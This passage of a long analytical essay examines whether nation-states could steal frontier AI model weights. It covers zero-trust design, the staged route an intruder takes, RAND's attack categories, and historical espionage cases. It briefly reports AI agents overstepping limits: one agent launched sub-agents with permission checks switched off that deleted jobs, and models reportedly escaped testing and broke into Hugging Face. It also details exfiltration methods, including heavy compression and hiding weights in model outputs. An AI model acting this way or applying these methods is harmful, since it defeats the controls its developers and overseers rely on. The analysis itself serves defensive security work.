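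A company's assurance that nobody has stolen its weights is weaker evidence than an admission of this kind, because it depends on the company's ability to notice a theft. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors at data-labelling firms had been using its models without permission, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks. Anthropic says that the contractors took no weights, which is very plausible, since they had only a key for sending requests to the models. But Anthropic needed a tip to discover careless contractors, so it might not notice a patient intelligence service.

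The number of reports about the December ratings is not strong evidence for them either. Within two days outlets in several countries had run the story, among them ynet and EconoTimes, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026). They all took the ratings from the Financial Times, which relied on the same two anonymous people. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also describes the security of frontier companies as broadly equivalent to SL3, but this is independent support only if it does not draw on the same assessments. Even Neuberger's agreement is not wholly separate from RAND's view, because she was one of the experts who contributed to the 2024 study. The ratings are believable because they fit well with Anthropic's own account. The reports include no comparable admission from OpenAI, so the evidence about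 OpenAI is weaker.

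## "Assume breach" as a rule for design

Security engineers long ago accepted premise 2 of the argument, that a company cannot close every way into its systems. They responded with a rule called "assume breach", which means designing a system as if an attacker were already inside part of it. Anyone who expects states to steal frontier weights can fairly cite the rule as the defenders' admission that attackers will get in, but not as an admission that they will get the weights.

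Microsoft was an early adopter of the strategy, which it had used since 2009, according to a post on its cloud blog by John Walton, one of its security managers. A "red team" attacked the company's own systems as a real intruder would, a "blue team" tried to catch it, and Microsoft later added a "green team" to fix the deeper faults. Walton also told a conference in Sydney that organisations needed to think in terms of "assume breach" over "prevent breach", according to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*. Microsoft's *Lessons Learned* still recommends trying to prevent breaches as well as assuming that one has happened.

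The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the American government's most sensitive networks. It publicly took the same position in December 2010, after WikiLeaks had released American diplomatic cables. Fox News quoted Debora Plunkett, who ran the protective side, as saying, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in." Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, commented that this was hardly new, since good security design already assumed it.

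The best-known sayings are blunter. In *Operation Shady Rat*, published by the security company McAfee in 2011, its researcher Dmitri Alperovitch divided 2,000 of the world's largest companies into "those that know they've been compromised and those that don't yet know". In March 2012 Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, told a security conference that there were only two types of companies: "Those that have been hacked, and those that will be" (Associated Press, 2012).

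Although both men worried about theft as well as entry, and did not suggest that intrusions are usually harmless, neither saying implies that an intruder always gets what they came for. Carr (2011) made this point against Alperovitch within days of the report, writing of intruders in *With Shady Rat, McAfee Indicts Itself As A Failed Company*: "All that matters is that they aren't leaving with your data."

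### What an engineer does differently

The fullest version of the rule is zero trust, a way of designing networks in which no user, device or program gets access merely because it is inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the American standards agency NIST, compares the older approach to an airport, where passengers go through one security checkpoint and everybody in the boarding area then counts as trusted. On such a network, an intruder who gets past the checkpoint can move around freely. Zero trust puts the checkpoints as close as possible to the things worth protecting, so that each trusted area is very small.

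The idea behind "zero trust" is older than the term. An industry group called the Jericho Forum was publicising the weaknesses of defending a network only at its perimeter in 2004, and John Kindervag later coined the term at the research company Forrester.

In a zero-trust system, every request for a file or service goes to a policy engine. It checks who is asking, which device they are using and whether that device has its security updates. It may also check the time, the user's location and how they normally behave. If the policy engine approves the request, another component opens a connection to that resource only, for a single session. Permission to read the company's messages therefore does not give an employee access to its models.

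NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) tells engineers to protect their most valuable assets first, and then every path to them. At an AI developer, that would mean starting with the weights. The engineers should then divide the network into segments, give each account only the access its work requires, and refuse everything else by default. They should also log changes, access and traffic, look for anything unusual, and prepare to assess the damage and recover quickly when something goes wrong.

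NIST and 24 collaborators built 19 working examples of zero trust from commercial products for NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*. But adopting it takes a lot of work. The first two phases of the programme in NSA's *Zero Trust Implementation Guideline Primer* (2026) contain 77 activities, and the NSA had not yet written the two advanced phases. The agency also warned in 2021 that administrators may tire of refusing requests and that users may find ways around the rules, either of which could remove much of the benefit.

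There is less evidence about how well zero trust works against the best attackers. The NSA illustrates its advice with hypothetical intrusions, and Rose and colleagues say it is not yet known how attackers will respond to zero trust. They also list tampering with access decisions as a threat. A state that took control of the policy engine could presumably approve its own requests.

### Getting in is not getting the weights

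"Assume breach" is a planning premise that an intruder will get into some part of the system. The claim that the weights will be stolen is a forecast that the intruder will also achieve their final goal. The two are easy to confuse because "breach" can mean either a break-in or a loss of data. The NSA paper says that zero trust "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred", which sounds like a prediction of defeat, but it adds that the system therefore limits access to what is needed. An architect likewise installs fire doors on the assumption that a fire will start somewhere, without forecasting that the whole building will burn down.

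The "assume breach" doctrine calls for dividing networks and limiting accounts because these measures can keep an intruder from reaching the most valuable asset. To get from premise 2 to the theft of weights, the argument must also show that an intruder who has got in somewhere can get through every remaining defense.

Suppose a spy wants a developer's weights and starts by targeting a recruiter who works there. On a traditional network, as the NSA describes it, the spy would use the recruiter's account to map the network, gain greater privileges and move from machine to machine until they reached the valuable data. A developer that assumes breach has a chance to stop the spy at each stage. Most of the ten controls that ai.rud.is lists from Anthropic's risk report apply at one or more of these stages.

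1. **The foothold.** If the spy has only the recruiter's password, the system can refuse to let them in from a computer it does not recognise. Anthropic lists device authorisation and hardware security keys. These checks help much less if the spy has taken over the recruiter's own laptop.
2. **Looking around.** The laptop should be able to reach the recruitment files and little else. The spy cannot easily map servers that the laptop is unable to contact. An allowlist of approved programs, another of Anthropic's controls, also makes it harder for the spy to run their own tools.
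3. **Gaining privileges and moving.** The spy now needs the account of someone with far more access. Anthropic makes its most powerful cloud accounts prove their identity again every hour, which limits how long a stolen session lasts. It also rejects privileged operations from unapproved network locations, so a stolen administrator's account may not work from a recruiter's laptop.
4. **Reaching the weights.** Even an administrator's account should not be enough, because access to the weights requires a second person's approval.
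5. **Exfiltration.** The spy has to send the file out past limits on outgoing data and restrictions on where cloud storage may be located, and its size is an obstacle in itself. A network that refuses unfamiliar connections by default may also block the link to the spy's own server.

Monitoring runs alongside all five stages, so each move the spy makes gives the developer another chance to notice. These controls are only described on paper and have unpublished caveats, but the list shows how much a spy may still have to do after breaking in.

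Some attackers skip most of this route. An engineer whose job involves handling the weights starts at the fourth stage, so a state that recruits one has far fewer barriers left to cross. The servers that run the model for customers are another difficulty. Rose and colleagues say their principles do not apply to anonymous, public-facing services, since a company cannot impose its internal rules on the general public. A developer can still limit which employees and machines can reach those servers from the inside.

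### Two cases that stopped short of the weights

In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites the incident as a reason for the US government to help protect developers. Nobody has reported that the intruder took any weights.

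This is what one would expect if OpenAI kept its messages and its models on separate systems, each with its own permissions. It was still a loss, because an intruder who reads employees' messages can learn algorithmic secrets without access to a model.

The other case is the contractors' misuse of Anthropic's models, which the company learned about from a tip in April 2026. The contractors had exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get their API key, and had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. Nobody took weights, reached customer data or breached the company's core networks.

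Detection failed for weeks before the tip, but the weights stayed safe because the key could not read the models' underlying files. Limiting what each credential can do protects the weights even when misuse goes unnoticed. The incident still was not harmless. Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that anyone used the access for biological weapons and worries far more about distillation.

The two cases refute the idea that every intrusion into an AI company ends with the loss of its weights. They are much weaker evidence about determined states. The contractors apparently wanted to use the models and made no known attempt to steal the weights, and The Cipher Brief does not say who broke into OpenAI or what they were after.

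### What a patient state could do with a foothold

A defender of the strong claim can reply that a state would not stop at the messaging system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Top G-Man says Anonymous, not Al-Qaeda, will be top security threat* (2012) reports that Mueller told the same conference that state-sponsored hackers "have the time, the money, and the resources to burrow in, and to wait". A spy who could read a developer's messages for a year might learn who approves access to the weights, which new data centre is behind schedule on security, and which engineer is unhappy. Each of these could help the spy get to the weights, and the spy could wait for somebody to make a mistake.

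A patient spy's success depends a great deal on detection. If a spy with a foothold needs four more steps to get the weights out, and the developer has an independent 50% chance of catching and expelling the spy at each step, the spy succeeds about 6% of the time. If the chance of being caught at each step is 20%, the spy succeeds about 41% of the time, and if it is 5%, about 81%. If nobody ever notices the spy, extra steps only cause delay, unless one of them is impossible for the spy to complete.

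Plunkett also said in 2010 that "the most sophisticated adversaries are going to go unnoticed on our networks". If that is true of top-priority state operations, a developer needs barriers that work even when nobody notices the spy, such as a limit on outgoing data that no software account can lift, and should not rely mainly on alarms. This is probably the best argument for the hardware limits that RAND introduces at SL4. The patient-state reply is therefore strong against a company that depends on spotting intruders, but weaker against one that has built such barriers properly.

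After an intrusion, three kinds of record would help investigators tell a spy who got stuck from one who succeeded:

- which accounts and machines the spy controlled, and whether any of them had permission to read the weights;
- every occasion on which someone read or copied the weights, compared with the approvals for it;
- how much data left the network, measured by equipment that the spy did not control.

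Records that show no sign of theft are good evidence that the weights were not stolen, provided they cover the whole time the spy was inside and the spy could not have edited them. Without such records, "we found no evidence of theft" means very little. Microsoft similarly says of its cloud service for storing passwords and keys that, without audit logs, it is often hard to establish which secrets an intruder reached.

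Anthropic has had one incident with records to check and one without. Mowshowitz points out that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that the company did not notice until it later went back over its records. In the other incident, an employee whose AI use the company was not logging set an AI agent to work on a computer cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but, according to ai.rud.is, cannot confirm it because there is no record to check. Neither incident involved a spy, but investigators looking for one would depend on the same kind of records.

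A developer can also collect evidence before anyone attacks. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) describes using simulated breaches to measure how well the company detects intruders and responds to them. An AI company could give a very skilled red team a recruiter's laptop and several months, and see whether the team reaches the weights. If good teams kept failing, a foothold would look much less dangerous, although even they would lack some of a state's tools. If a team got out a dummy file the size of the weights without setting off an alarm, the patient-state reply would look right, at least for that company.

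## Many ways in and a very large file to take out

The argument's second premise is that a frontier developer has more ways in than it can close. In the strongest version of this premise, the developer has to protect its people, buildings, software, suppliers and customer service all at once, while all of them keep changing. The state needs only one weakness, chooses where to look for it, and can keep looking for years. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said of persistent attackers that "the attack surface is the vulnerability. Finding a bug there is just a detail." If Dowd is right, a state only needs the company to have many parts, and does not need to know in advance which one is weak.

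### Thirty-eight attacks in nine categories

RAND generally required a documented real case before listing an attack. It made exceptions for some attacks that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely, and for a few that several experts vouched for without public evidence.

| Category | Attacks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Using unpatched flaws or zero-days |
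| Misusing real credentials | 4 | Tricking staff, guessing passwords |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Breaking encryption, planting back doors |
| Going round the main defences | 3 | Finding badly configured systems or forgotten copies |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, imitating a model from its answers |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping, side channels |
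| Physical access | 7 | Planting devices, armed break-in, military takeover |
| Suppliers | 3 | Tampering with equipment or outside code |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a spy as a job applicant |

A developer has to defend against all nine categories of attack, because strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. RAND also assumes that its list is missing some attacks because only states know them, and there are precedents for this. Academics published a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the NSA already knew about it then.

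The figure of 38 slightly overstates the number of separate routes to the weights, because a spy would use many of these attacks together, for example by stealing a password and then using it to gain greater privileges. A few of the attacks, such as a military takeover, are very unlikely for a developer in the United States, but even ten realistic routes would be a lot to guard.

### People, code, suppliers and customers

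Frontier developers have thousands of employees and contractors, and some applicants are impostors. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that Anthropic told investors before its stock market listing that applicants with false identities had targeted it, and that state-backed actors could pressure staff after they join. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, one of the cases that have drawn attention to spying in Silicon Valley.

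Recruiting an existing employee may be easier than it sounds. RAND points out that a spy can hide their link to a foreign state and pretend to work for a cause the employee already believes in. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast might help someone posing as a campaigner for slower progress, without ever learning that the person works for a foreign state.

In response, OpenAI has installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services to watch for risks among its own staff, and Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry group working towards SL5, explained in the talk *Security* that companies cannot simply copy the government's methods. American security clearances take too long for the industry, and extreme compartmentalization, in which people know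 only their own part of the work, would slow research too much.

Code and infrastructure change daily, so a security review is out of date by the time it is finished. RAND considers machine-learning software less secure than what most engineers are used to, because people build it quickly and rely on many outside packages. Researchers also make copies of the weights, and backups, half-trained versions and files that somebody meant to delete may sit on servers the security team does not know about. Thiergart said in May 2025 that researchers sometimes still had weights on their laptops.

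In 2023 Microsoft accidentally made 38 terabytes of confidential data public, including passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages, because one access token gave wider permissions than intended. The exposed data was nearly seven times the size of Kimi K3's weights at two bytes each. Disconnecting a network from the internet does not fully prevent accidental exposure. One expert told RAND that unintended communication happens about 300 times a year on classified networks, which should have no internet connection.

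Suppliers and cloud hosts add people and buildings that the developer does not control. Anthropic has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, written by an investment platform before the full filing became public, mentions a commitment of over $100 billion to Amazon's cloud business and a reported contract worth $1.25 billion a month with xAI, a competitor. An outside data centre that runs a model normally needs a copy of it and has its own guards, technicians and administrators, though these sums do not show where the weights are. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report, adds that data centres depend on some components made in China, and that responsibility for stopping certain attacks is split among several vendors.

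Open-source components have already caused security problems. RAND cites flaws in Ray, a tool that many leading AI companies use, which let attackers tamper with models and steal computing power. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and machine-learning tools, according to *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). No state was involved, but a capable intelligence service could presumably have got in too.

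Customers have to reach the model over the internet, so some copies must sit behind a service that anyone can pay to use. Researchers have recovered one layer of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could recover a whole model this way, with answers from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". Distillation does not give rivals the weights, but it is a more immediate worry for the companies. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that rivals who buy other people's conversations with a model are hard to stop.

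### How to read the feasibility scores

RAND's experts imagined an average company at SL1 and counted any step towards the weights as a success, so a high feasibility score is not a prediction of theft. If an attack targeted a particular defence, they assumed the company had it. Each score also describes the most capable attacker in the class.

A bribery score of 5 out of 5 for top-priority operations would mean that such an operation could very probably bribe somebody useful at an ordinary technology company. We would still know little about the chance that the bribe leads to a stolen model. OpenAI and Anthropic are also not ordinary in this sense, since the reviews Faisal describes put them at or just below SL3.

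The scores could also be too low for some attacks, because they describe what was feasible in 2024 and leave out methods the experts didn't know about. RAND also warns against judging an attack by the cost of developing it from nothing, since a state that already has the tools can reuse them for much less. The scores are therefore decent evidence that a state can get into an AI company, which few people dispute, but poor evidence that it can get the weights out.

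### Few places and a huge file

The main objection to premise 2 is that attackers have very few ways to take the weights out, even if they have many ways into a developer's systems. A careful developer keeps the weights in a handful of places. Most of its staff need only to send the model text and read its answers, not to read the file itself. The file is also enormous, and IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible" partly because so much data is hard to move secretly.

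Suppose a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and a spy can send out 1 gigabyte a day without anyone noticing. Sending the whole file would take about 2,000 days, or five and a half years, by which time the developer will have replaced the model several times. If the spy first compresses the file sixteenfold, the transfer takes 125 days. A state could easily wait that long, and the model might still be among the best.

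A developer can reduce how much data leaves each day. At SL3, RAND suggests limiting the total output of researchers who run their own code on the weights to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. At SL4, it suggests a limit of about 5% per year that covers every connection out of the protected system and is enforced by hardware such as low-capacity cables. A copy compressed sixteenfold is about 6% of the original size, so a thief who used the whole allowance would need more than six years under the first limit and fifteen months under the second.

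Some of RAND's details do not fit such a low total. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month, with perhaps 50 accounts. A spy with one account would need more than 80 years to remove a 1-terabyte model, or about five years with sixteenfold compression. But a spy who controlled all 50 accounts could remove the compressed copy in under six weeks. There therefore has to be a limit on the total as well as on each account.

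### How far a thief could compress the weights

The sixteenfold figure comes from *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026). Companies often compress models two- to fourfold to run them more cheaply, but they cannot go much further because the compressed model has to work immediately. A thief can compress the model more because they can repair it later. Brown and colleagues replaced small groups of weights with similar entries from a shared codebook, which made the model much smaller but damaged it, and then repaired it with some further training.

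The first test of this compression used Qwen2-1.5B, an open-weight model with 1.5 billion weights, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. The original model scored 56.5%. A version compressed from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is closer to fourteenfold compression than sixteenfold, scored 54.9% after repair training on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of the text used to train the original. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, so the model's abilities must have survived in the compressed file.

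The exam score doesn't capture all of the damage. The compressed model also became worse at predicting ordinary web text, with the probability it gave to the correct next token falling by about a third on average. A larger model, with 7 billion weights, also did worse on the exam, falling from 70.5% to 61.2% at 2.26 bits per weight and to 48.5% at 1.52. The comparison is not quite fair, because the larger model received only a twentieth as much repair training.

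Brown and colleagues suspect that very large models are easier to compress. They compressed Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights, 160-fold to 0.1 bits per weight, and the restored weights stayed numerically close to the originals. If a frontier model still worked after that much compression, a thief could get it past the SL4 limit in about six weeks. But they did not run full tests on the compressed Llama, so it is unclear how well it still works. Sixteenfold compression of a frontier model seems to me a plausible assumption for defenders, but nobody has published a test of it.

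The paper also estimates how long a theft would take if the thief already controls a server and hides the data in ordinary-looking answers to accounts that the thief has set up. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c is the fraction left after compression, E is the number of bits each customer receives per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If the developer has a fixed chance p of noticing each day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T.

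Brown and colleagues assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights (3.6 terabytes), at most 200,000 accounts, and hidden data in at most a tenth of each answer. At those upper limits, the formula gives these times:

| What customers receive | Full-size file | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 118 days | 4 days |
| Text, images and voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
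| Text, images, voice and video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

Adding images to text speeds up the theft about fiftyfold, more than the compression does. The paper therefore suggests, as one defence, keeping the language model on machines that send out only text and producing images and sound elsewhere. The estimated theft times are optimistic for the thief, who would need 200,000 accounts at once and a degree of compression that clearly damaged the small model.

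Detection matters as much as speed. With the paper's assumed 0.1% chance of detection per day, the spy in the 2-terabyte example has about a 14% chance of going undetected for 2,000 days and an 88% chance for 125 days. If the developer raises the daily chance of detection to 1%, even the 125-day theft succeeds only about 28% of the time.

Customer traffic makes a limit harder to set. The 100 million daily users in the paper's example would receive about 3 terabytes of text a day, nearly the size of the model. A thief could hide 1 gigabyte in that traffic even if the company capped its total output, so the cap has to apply to small groups of machines. To keep each group under RAND's limit of 5% of the model's size a year, the company would have to split the traffic over about 6,000 groups, which is a lot but perhaps not impossible for a developer with hundreds of thousands of chips.

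Brown and colleagues tested three other defences on small models:

- Extra training to make the weights harder to compress helped by only 3 to 10%.
- Constantly changing the weights, in ways that leave the model's answers the same, is meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces stolen at different times. The researchers undid this cheaply for a single layer, but recovering a whole model looked much harder.
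- A hidden watermark can record when and where a copy came from. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training, but they did not test it against deliberate removal.

They favour the watermark because it is cheap and works fairly well. But it only helps after a theft, and only if the developer can examine the stolen copy, which a state could keep secret.

### Ways around the limit

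A limit on network traffic does nothing against a thief who does not use the network. Brown and colleagues assume the thief has no physical access, but someone who can connect a drive to the right machine could carry 2 terabytes out in a pocket.

An attacker can also get around a limit on the main copy of the weights by stealing a copy that a researcher has left on a server with no limit. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging and studying models need full access to the weights, so researchers have an everyday reason to want copies they can read freely.

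Insiders may also be able to lift the limit. Some administrators and legal staff have emergency access that bypasses the normal controls, and RAND would let up to 20 people make copies of the weights even at SL3. RAND would also require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy, so a spy would have to recruit or deceive more than one of them. A limit built into the hardware is harder to lift, but an insider could still be among the people who install and maintain that hardware.

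These replies only partly support premise 2. Thousands of people and programs may offer a way into the company, but far fewer offer a way around a well-enforced limit on outgoing data, and a developer can watch those few much more closely. The size of the file does little to protect a developer that has lost track of its copies.

Even a careful developer must send the full weights to each new data centre it starts using, and during the transfer terabytes of outgoing data look normal. Encryption protects the file on the way unless the spy also has the key. Many experts think side-channel attacks are too slow to leak a model's full weights, but RAND points out that they can leak a key, which is tiny by comparison.

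## What the history of state espionage shows

People who expect states to steal frontier weights often argue from precedent. The United States has lost fighter designs, nuclear secrets and its own hacking tools, although it had strong reasons to protect them and far more practice at doing so than any AI company. Other secrets have stayed safe for years against capable opponents. The reasons matter because weights resemble some of those secrets much more than others.

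### What the United States failed to keep

The Office of Personnel Management keeps records on American government employees, including the forms people fill in to get a security clearance. Jeffrey Ladish, in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, says these forms cover nearly everything a blackmailer would want, such as debts, past relationships and foreign contacts. Hackers whom American officials linked to China copied the office's background records on 21.5 million people and the fingerprints of 5.6 million.

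In 2016, a committee of the House of Representatives reconstructed the theft from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM). In spring 2014, OPM was already watching one intruder when another got in with a contractor's credentials. In late May it expelled the first but missed the second, who copied the background records that summer and the fingerprints the following March. OPM discovered the second break-in in April 2015, about eleven months after it began. The CIA kept its staff's records elsewhere, so, according to Ladish, China could infer that supposed diplomats who were missing from the files were spies.

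Hackers stole design data for the F-35 fighter over several years. Ladish puts the cost of the aircraft's intellectual property at more than $50 billion, and says Chinese hackers broke into the less secure companies in the supply chain and used them to reach others. In April 2009 the Wall Street Journal reported that intruders had been getting into the project's computers since at least 2007 and had copied several terabytes of data. The intruders encrypted the data as they removed it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken. Former officials told the newspaper that the intruders had not reached the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. In 2016 somebody took about 30 gigabytes of military data, some of it on the F-35, from an Australian subcontractor with around 50 employees.

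American intelligence agencies have also lost control of their hacking tools. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA tools. The newest files in the first batch dated from 2013, so the group may have had them for about three years. Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were or how they got the tools.

The CIA knows that Joshua Schulte, one of its programmers, copied its hacking tools in April 2016. WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's investigators estimated that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. They found that staff shared administrators' passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. If a hostile state had received the data and kept quiet, they wrote, "we might still be unaware of the loss". Nobody has confirmed that a foreign state carried out either this theft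 or the NSA one, though people sometimes cite both as examples of state theft.

The wartime case is the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941, came to the isolated American laboratory at Los Alamos in August 1944. By June 1945 he had given a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb with its main dimensions, weeks before the Americans tested one. The Soviet Union needed four years to produce the plutonium and build a close copy, which it tested in August 1949. Fuchs confessed in January 1950.

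Similar breaches are still being reported. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) relays a New York Times story of 4 December 2026, in which American officials said they suspected hackers tied to China of breaking into several agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI. The hackers reportedly used Artex, a tool that automates attacks with AI and lets them move quickly between targets. China usually denies such accusations, and the story does not establish what, if anything, the hackers took.

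All this is strong evidence that an owner's wish to keep a secret is not enough to protect it. It also weakens the objection to premise 2 that weights are too big to steal. Almost two decades ago, thieves stole several terabytes of F-35 data, which is about the size of a large frontier model. Insiders have taken even more. In 2016, the FBI seized some 50 terabytes of digital material from the home of Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, though not all of it was classified and prosecutors did not show that he had passed any of it on.

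These cases differ from the theft of weights in other ways. OPM's records and the F-35 data were on ordinary networked machines at several organisations because many people had to read them for their jobs. Fuchs understood the bomb well enough to write down the important parts. Schulte's theft is the closest parallel, because he took a large store of files that would work for anyone who had them. But a company at RAND's SL3 should not have the weaknesses that the CIA's investigators described, so we can learn little from the case about what SL4 or SL5 could stop.

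### Model weights so far

The best-known leaks of model weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta began giving its Llama models to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French developer Mistral, soon confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access.

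Miqu is the more instructive of the two. The leaked copy was compressed and still worked well, which fits the finding by Brown and colleagues that a thief doesn't need the full-size file. Mensch said the copy carried a watermark. It came from a customer, so Mistral's own security had little to do with the leak.

A break-in did expose weights at a smaller company. In October 2022 NovelAI, which sells AI-generated stories and images, confirmed that an intruder had got into its code repositories. The files that then spread online included its image models, which were customised versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. Nobody has linked the intruder to a state.

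The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. NovelAI is arguably an exception, but the finding appears to be right for frontier developers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were among the organisations that reviewed the report. They were in a position to know of a case, but they would have had reasons not to disclose one.

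The closest case to a confirmed theft since then was in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a startup that helps other companies run models. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), Fireworks said an intruder using its internal credentials had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of customers' accounts. Later that month, an intruder got into its development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that investigators traced the earlier attack to a well-known criminal group seeking money. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the incomplete models as unfinished weights and says the attackers wanted access tokens to resell.

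Criminals probably got access to some weights, without making much effort to find them. Fireworks mainly runs and customises open-weight models, so these were probably partly trained variants of models anyone can download. As of early December 2026, no frontier developer has publicly confirmed a theft of its weights.

States are interested in AI companies. AsiaOne cites the security company CrowdStrike, which said in June 2026 that hackers affiliated with China had been the biggest espionage threat to technology companies over the past year. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking employees of the software company Palantir. The known losses, however, are of things other than model weights. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, spent about a year from May 2022 copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and the software that coordinates them, and a jury convicted Ding of economic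 espionage for China's benefit in January 2026. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that American agencies have also accused Chinese companies of distilling American models.

### Secrets that held

A secret that was kept is a counterexample only if we know that a capable state tried to steal it and failed. We also need to know what protected it. Some technologies stay exclusive because rivals can't build them even with the documents, and weights don't have that protection.

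| Secret | Did a capable state try? | How do we know it failed? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra, against Germany | Partly | Captured German records | Secrecy |
| GCHQ's public-key cryptography | Unknown | We don't | Secrecy |
| The attack known to the designers of DES | Unknown | We don't | Secrecy |
| Western jet engines, against China | Yes, for years | China still imports engines for its main airliner | Know-how |
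| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, against China | Yes | No known chips from a Chinese machine by December 2025 | Know-how and suppliers |
| Root keys of the web | Probably | No known misuse of a copied key | Secrecy, enforced by hardware |

**Ultra** was the intelligence Britain got by breaking German ciphers, above all those of the Enigma machine. By the end of the war, some 9,000 people worked at Bletchley Park, the centre of the effort, and commanders used the results constantly. Germany never found out, though its navy investigated several times whether somebody was reading its messages. Each time it concluded that Enigma was secure, according to German records the Allies captured. The British government kept the secret from the public until 1974.

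Germany was a capable opponent in codebreaking and read an important British naval cipher for much of the war, but it was bad at placing spies. MI5, the British security service, controlled practically all of Germany's agents in Britain and used them to send false reports to Germany. A secret known to 9,000 people was still vulnerable to a country that was better at recruiting spies. John Cairncross, who worked at Bletchley Park in 1942 and 1943, was a Soviet agent and carried decrypted messages out to his handlers.

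Espionage against the atomic bomb project followed the same pattern. In August 1945, hidden microphones recorded the astonishment of German physicists, held by the British at a country house, at the news of Hiroshima. The Soviet Union had known about the project for years. In both cases the state that failed had few or no sympathisers on the inside, and the state that succeeded had several. Germany's failure is therefore little reassurance to a developer today unless it is sure that nobody on its staff would help a foreign government.

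**Public-key cryptography** lets two people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. James Ellis, at the British signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out in 1970 that it was possible, and two colleagues found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. GCHQ did not disclose the work until 1997, but the secret was worth keeping for only about seven years, because researchers in the United States had independently published the same ideas by 1977.

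We also don't know whether the Soviet Union had Ellis's discovery. Geoffrey Prime, a Russian-language linguist, worked for GCHQ from 1968 to 1977 and spied for the KGB throughout, so the Soviet Union had an agent inside GCHQ for the whole period in which the secret had value. No public evidence connects Prime with the discovery, which was far removed from a linguist's work.

IBM designed **DES**, an American encryption standard of the 1970s, to resist differential cryptanalysis, an attack that IBM and the NSA knew about long before academics did. At the NSA's request, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret. The design itself was public, so any mathematician could study it and try to work out those reasons. No academic did for well over a decade, which shows that a method can stay hidden even when its effects are in plain view. But Soviet codebreakers who found or stole the technique would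 not have published it either, so this case, like GCHQ's, is evidence only about how long the public can remain ignorant.

China tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, wanted to know how GE makes engine fans from composite materials, which no other company had managed to copy. In 2017 Xu arranged for a GE engineer to be invited to give a talk at a university in Nanjing, paid the engineer's expenses and later began asking for technical details. GE, which had found out and was working with the FBI, let the engineer send a harmless document. Xu then asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work laptop. Belgian police arrested Xu in April 2018, when he came to meet the engineer, and an American court sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

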